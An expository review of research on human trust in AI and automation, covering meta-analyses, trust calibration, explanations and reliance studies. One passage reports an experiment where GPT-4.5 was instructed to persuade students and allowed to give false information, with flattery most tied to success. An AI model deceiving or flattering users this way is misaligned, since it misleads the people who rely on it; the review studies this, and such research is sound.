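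In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) analyse 287 effect sizes, covering more than 119,000 people. They suggest that people judge AI partly as a tool and partly as an agent that acts on its own, and that the same feature can look different depending on which they have in mind. For example, someone who wants a tool may prefer a general-purpose system because it saves learning several others, while someone who wants an adviser may prefer a specialist, just as they would choose a divorce lawyer to handle a divorce.

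Li and colleagues found that acceptance of an AI depends on its capability, its anthropomorphism, whether it is a specialist or a generalist, and whether it only gives advice or carries out the task itself. The first two factors fit easily into Hancock's categories. The last two are harder to place, and they have become more important now that AI agents work unsupervised on long tasks.

Li and colleagues found a small overall reluctance to accept AI, which has been shrinking. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, starts from the observation that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated service agents than to human ones, and examines how humanlike, warm and competent customers find each kind.

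There is now some evidence on chatbots, where the 2021 analysis was weakest. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of forty publications up to December 2024, found that both the system's features and its anthropomorphism increased trust. Perceived usefulness affected trust more in Western cultures, and anthropomorphism affected it more in Eastern ones.

The most direct evidence on current assistants comes from a single study, not a meta-analysis. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, examined more than 2,000 interactions between people and large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Competence predicted trust, as Hancock's work would suggest, and so did warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what another person thinks or feels. The effects were stronger in conversations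 about personal matters, such as relationship advice, than in those about objective topics.

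## Do the findings show how to match trust to what a machine can do?

The findings don't directly show how to match trust to what a machine can do. Hancock's group pooled evidence on what raises or lowers trust, but a change can raise average trust without narrowing the gap between a person's trust and the machine's ability.

### Why raising trust may not improve calibration

Suppose a machine is right 70 percent of the time. Ann expects it to be right 50 percent of the time, and Ben expects 85 percent. The manufacturer then gives the machine a friendlier voice, which raises both expectations by 10 points but doesn't change its accuracy.

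| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Ann's expectation | 50% (error of 20) | 60% (error of 10) |
| Ben's expectation | 85% (error of 15) | 95% (error of 25) |
| Average expectation | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Average error | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |

With the new voice, Ben's error grew by as much as Ann's shrank, so the average error stayed the same. Anyone who measured only trust would still call the voice a success. Comparing average trust with accuracy would also be misleading, because before the change the average expectation was only 2.5 points from the truth, although Ann was wrong by 20 points and Ben by 15.

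In symbols, if T is the success rate a person expects and A is the machine's actual success rate, the person's error is T − A. A design change alters it by

ΔT − ΔA

where Δ means "change in". The meta-analyses estimate only the effect on trust. They also express it in standard deviations of trust ratings, or as a correlation, so one couldn't subtract ΔA even if one knew it. Someone who rates their trust at 5 out of 7 isn't predicting that the machine will be right 71 percent of the time.

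Making a machine more reliable can change both T and A. If engineers raised the accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and Ann's and Ben's expectations both rose by 10 points, they would misjudge the machine as badly as before. If their expectations didn't change, Ann's error would grow to 30 points and Ben's would shrink to 5. Ross's effect sizes show that trust generally rose with reliability, but not whether it rose far enough.

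Making a machine more humanlike can change T alone, which helps people like Ann and misleads people like Ben even further.

The group has not always stated calibration as its goal. In 2020, *Evolving Trust in Robots* aimed at "appropriate levels of trust", which amounts to calibration. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that designers could use the AI findings to build systems that "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". Whether that improves calibration depends on what the designers want, and a company selling an AI adviser may want more trust than its advice deserves. Hancock warned in his slides from the same year that the group's model could increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems".

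### Explanations as a test case

Many researchers have hoped that people would trust AI more if it came with explanations of its outputs. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20, or about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The variance they report between studies, 0.009, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, so most of the true correlations would lie roughly between 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations therefore seem to go with slightly more trust in most settings. (The evidence has some oddities. Atf and Lewis write that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, and it's unclear how these yielded correlations.)

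This doesn't show that explanations help people decide when to trust an AI. An ideal explanation might not change average trust. Suppose an AI is right four times out of five, and its explanations raise trust by 15 points when it is right and lower trust by 60 points when it is wrong. The average change is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0. A meta-analysis of trust levels would find no effect, even though users had become much better at spotting errors. It would find a positive effect for a persuasive explanation that raised trust equally in right and wrong answers, even though that explanation wouldn't help users tell them apart.

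Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, avoided this problem by including only studies that measured trust, specified how capable the system was, and related the two. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether extra trust is appropriate without knowing the system's ability. The inclusion rules for Hancock's 2021 analysis didn't require information about ability.

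There is evidence on calibration itself, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that the way researchers measured it often limited what they could conclude. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues recommended adding other measures to the usual questionnaire, which is given after a single interaction. Their suggestions included physiological measures related to the hormone oxytocin, and trust games, in which people show trust by handing over money that the other player may or may not return. Trust games are awkward to adapt to machines. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

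Trust questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found that 13 gave no clear definition of trust. Nearly all asked about qualities such as competence, and 24 also asked about emotional ones such as care or benevolence. Researchers can compare a rating of competence with a machine's record, but it's unclear what they could compare a rating of care with.

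In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behavior. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four five-minute sessions, doing four jobs at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. They could hand any job to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in two sessions and 90 percent reliable in the other two. They answered a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation before the sessions, and another about their trust in this system after each session.

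Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability. Their use depended more on the task and their workload. They handed tracking over to the automation more often than communications, and when they were busy they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on. Workload had a similar effect on Daly's participants.

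With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. A simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

The aviators also may not have been wrong to use both versions equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough, and greater use of the automation went with higher scores. Someone who gets a job right 60 percent of the time should trust a machine that gets it right 90 percent of the time more than one that gets it right 70 percent of the time, but should still hand the job to either one, assuming that everyone's mistakes are equally serious.

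That complicates the usual test of calibration. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically vary how trustworthy an AI tool is and record how much people rely on it. They treat the result as evidence about both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although these are different concepts. The person with the two machines would seem badly calibrated on such a test, despite knowing exactly how good each one was.

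### Do people learn how good a machine is?

Researchers can measure calibration more directly by asking people to judge a machine and then comparing their judgments with its performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 assessments of skin lesions, made by an AI that looks for melanoma, to 418 people in the UK. Participants rated their trust in each assessment from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy, but never learned the correct diagnosis. Trust averaged 70 and estimated accuracy 72. The two ratings correlated at 0.87, so participants barely distinguished between them.

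Before the task, groups received different introductions to the AI. Examples of confident or unconfident assessments made little difference. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Compared with an introduction without examples, this warning affected the calibration of the case-by-case ratings in only about half of the analyses. It had no reliable effect on a general trust questionnaire. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

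Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in the calibration of their trust ratings, compared with about 3 percent for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of the AI's predictions mattered more than prior information. But some of the 31 percent results from how they calculated calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance. Because the AI's performance differed between sets, calibration would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The set accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

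Ventura and colleagues also had to choose what to count as performance. They used six measures, including overall accuracy and recall (the share of actual melanomas that the AI caught). An AI that called every lesion a melanoma would have perfect recall but poor accuracy. Hancock raises the same difficulty in his slides, where he asks how to establish objective levels of reliability. Reliability must be even harder to establish for a general-purpose assistant, which may be excellent at algebra but poor at remembering case law.

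*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance as well as opinions. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the percentage of students who then adopted its answer.

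| Experiment | Did students learn the correct answers? | Model always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3 | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |

(The figures are lower in the third experiment because the final question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. In the first two, it was one that the student was unsure about.)

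Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied more on the model with the better record, but the others didn't (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance). The third experiment is the most convincing because Jones and colleagues randomly chose who would learn the answers.

In the second experiment, students recognized that the model that had always been right made fewer errors than the other two. They rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the others. But they followed all three models about equally. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have concluded that the students' trust partly matched the models' accuracy.

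These results qualify the finding that reliability raises trust, because greater reliability can lead people to rely more on a machine only if they can notice the difference. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, and may not find out for months whether its career or financial advice was good.

Learning the answers didn't fully protect the students either. In the first experiment, 61 percent accepted the model's fifth answer after it had been wrong four times in a row. In the third, the fifth answer was always wrong, and 67 percent of students gave up a correct answer because of the model that had been right until then. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but the model's behavior had changed.

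The experiments also illustrate Hancock's concern about malevolent systems. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to be persuasive and allowed it to give false information. In the first experiment, students who had used the model that was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. An assistant that is consistently and deliberately wrong is unusual, though, and the questions were hard enough that people's average accuracy was close to chance. People also had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 84 percent of the time if it was true and 57 percent if it was false.

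### Are lists of factors specific enough for designers?

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, object that lists of factors like Hancock's aren't specific enough to guide design. A search robot might drive well on flat ground but often fall on stairs. Its designer may know that reliability, transparency and training all affect trust, but still has to decide whether the robot should stop and call the operator at every staircase, display its chance of falling, or refuse to climb. An average effect of reliability across many robots doesn't help with that choice.

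Hancock and colleagues partly conceded this in 2011, when they wrote that more research was needed to develop specific design heuristics. They claimed only that knowing which features of a robot affect trust makes it possible to predict "to some degree" how trust will develop. This is a fair defense of the list as a guide to what to study, but the search robot's designer would face the same decision even with the longer lists in the later analyses.

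Wischnewski and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that people who engage too little when working alongside a machine may be trusting it too much, while those who engage too much may distrust it. Software could track how often users check the machine's work and step in when the pattern looks wrong. Ben might get a reminder of the machine's recent mistakes and Ann evidence of its successes, whereas a friendlier voice would shift their trust in the same direction. This would still require a standard for how much checking is appropriate, which again depends on how good the machine is.

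### When a machine is too fast

Even perfectly calibrated trust is useful only if people have time to act on it. Hancock warns in his slides that machines may become so much faster than people that there will be "no time to either trust or distrust". An operator would then have to decide in advance whether to switch the machine on and what to let it do.

Hancock returns to two metaphors from his 1987 book of essays as a possible way forward. In one, a shepherd sets the goal and a sheepdog works out how to move the sheep. In the other, people shape the boundaries within which a system operates, as the designer of a Japanese garden might. If people controlled fast machines through such boundaries, they would need to know how well the boundaries worked, which they couldn't learn by asking users how much they trusted the machine.
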